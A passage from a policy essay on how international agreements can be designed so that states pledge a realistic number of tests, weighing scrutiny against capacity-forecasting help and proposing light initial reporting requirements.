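The worry that states would join but promise less is better founded. In the earlier example, a government that minded a shortfall three times as much as a surplus pledged 9 tests. If public review makes it mind a shortfall nine times as much, its best pledge falls to 8.4. But if reviewers or partner institutes also help it predict its capacity, cutting its margin of error from 2 tests to 1, it pledges 9.2. Practical help can therefore offset the effect of scrutiny on the size of a pledge. In a summary of their working paper, Tørstad and Wiborg similarly suggest that some states with ambiguous climate targets would promise more if there were less ambiguity.

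A lower pledge isn't always a loss, either. *The Ambition Trap* (2025) reports that the more ambitious a climate pledge is, the less likely the country is to implement it. A government that promises eight tests and runs all of them does more than one that promises 20 and runs five. The main danger is that a government lowers its effort along with its promise. The model does not cover this because it treats what a state can deliver as given.

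States could reduce the risk of scaring others away by requiring only a date, a baseline and a yearly report at first, and making the rest optional. These requirements take little effort to meet and make it possible to check whether anything has changed. Upfront money and independent review are more demanding, so willing states could adopt them first and offer them to the others later. The United States or China could join for incident warnings alone, using the same form and the same yearly date. A government that won't accept even a dated report on a single act probably wouldn't have changed its behavior by signing.
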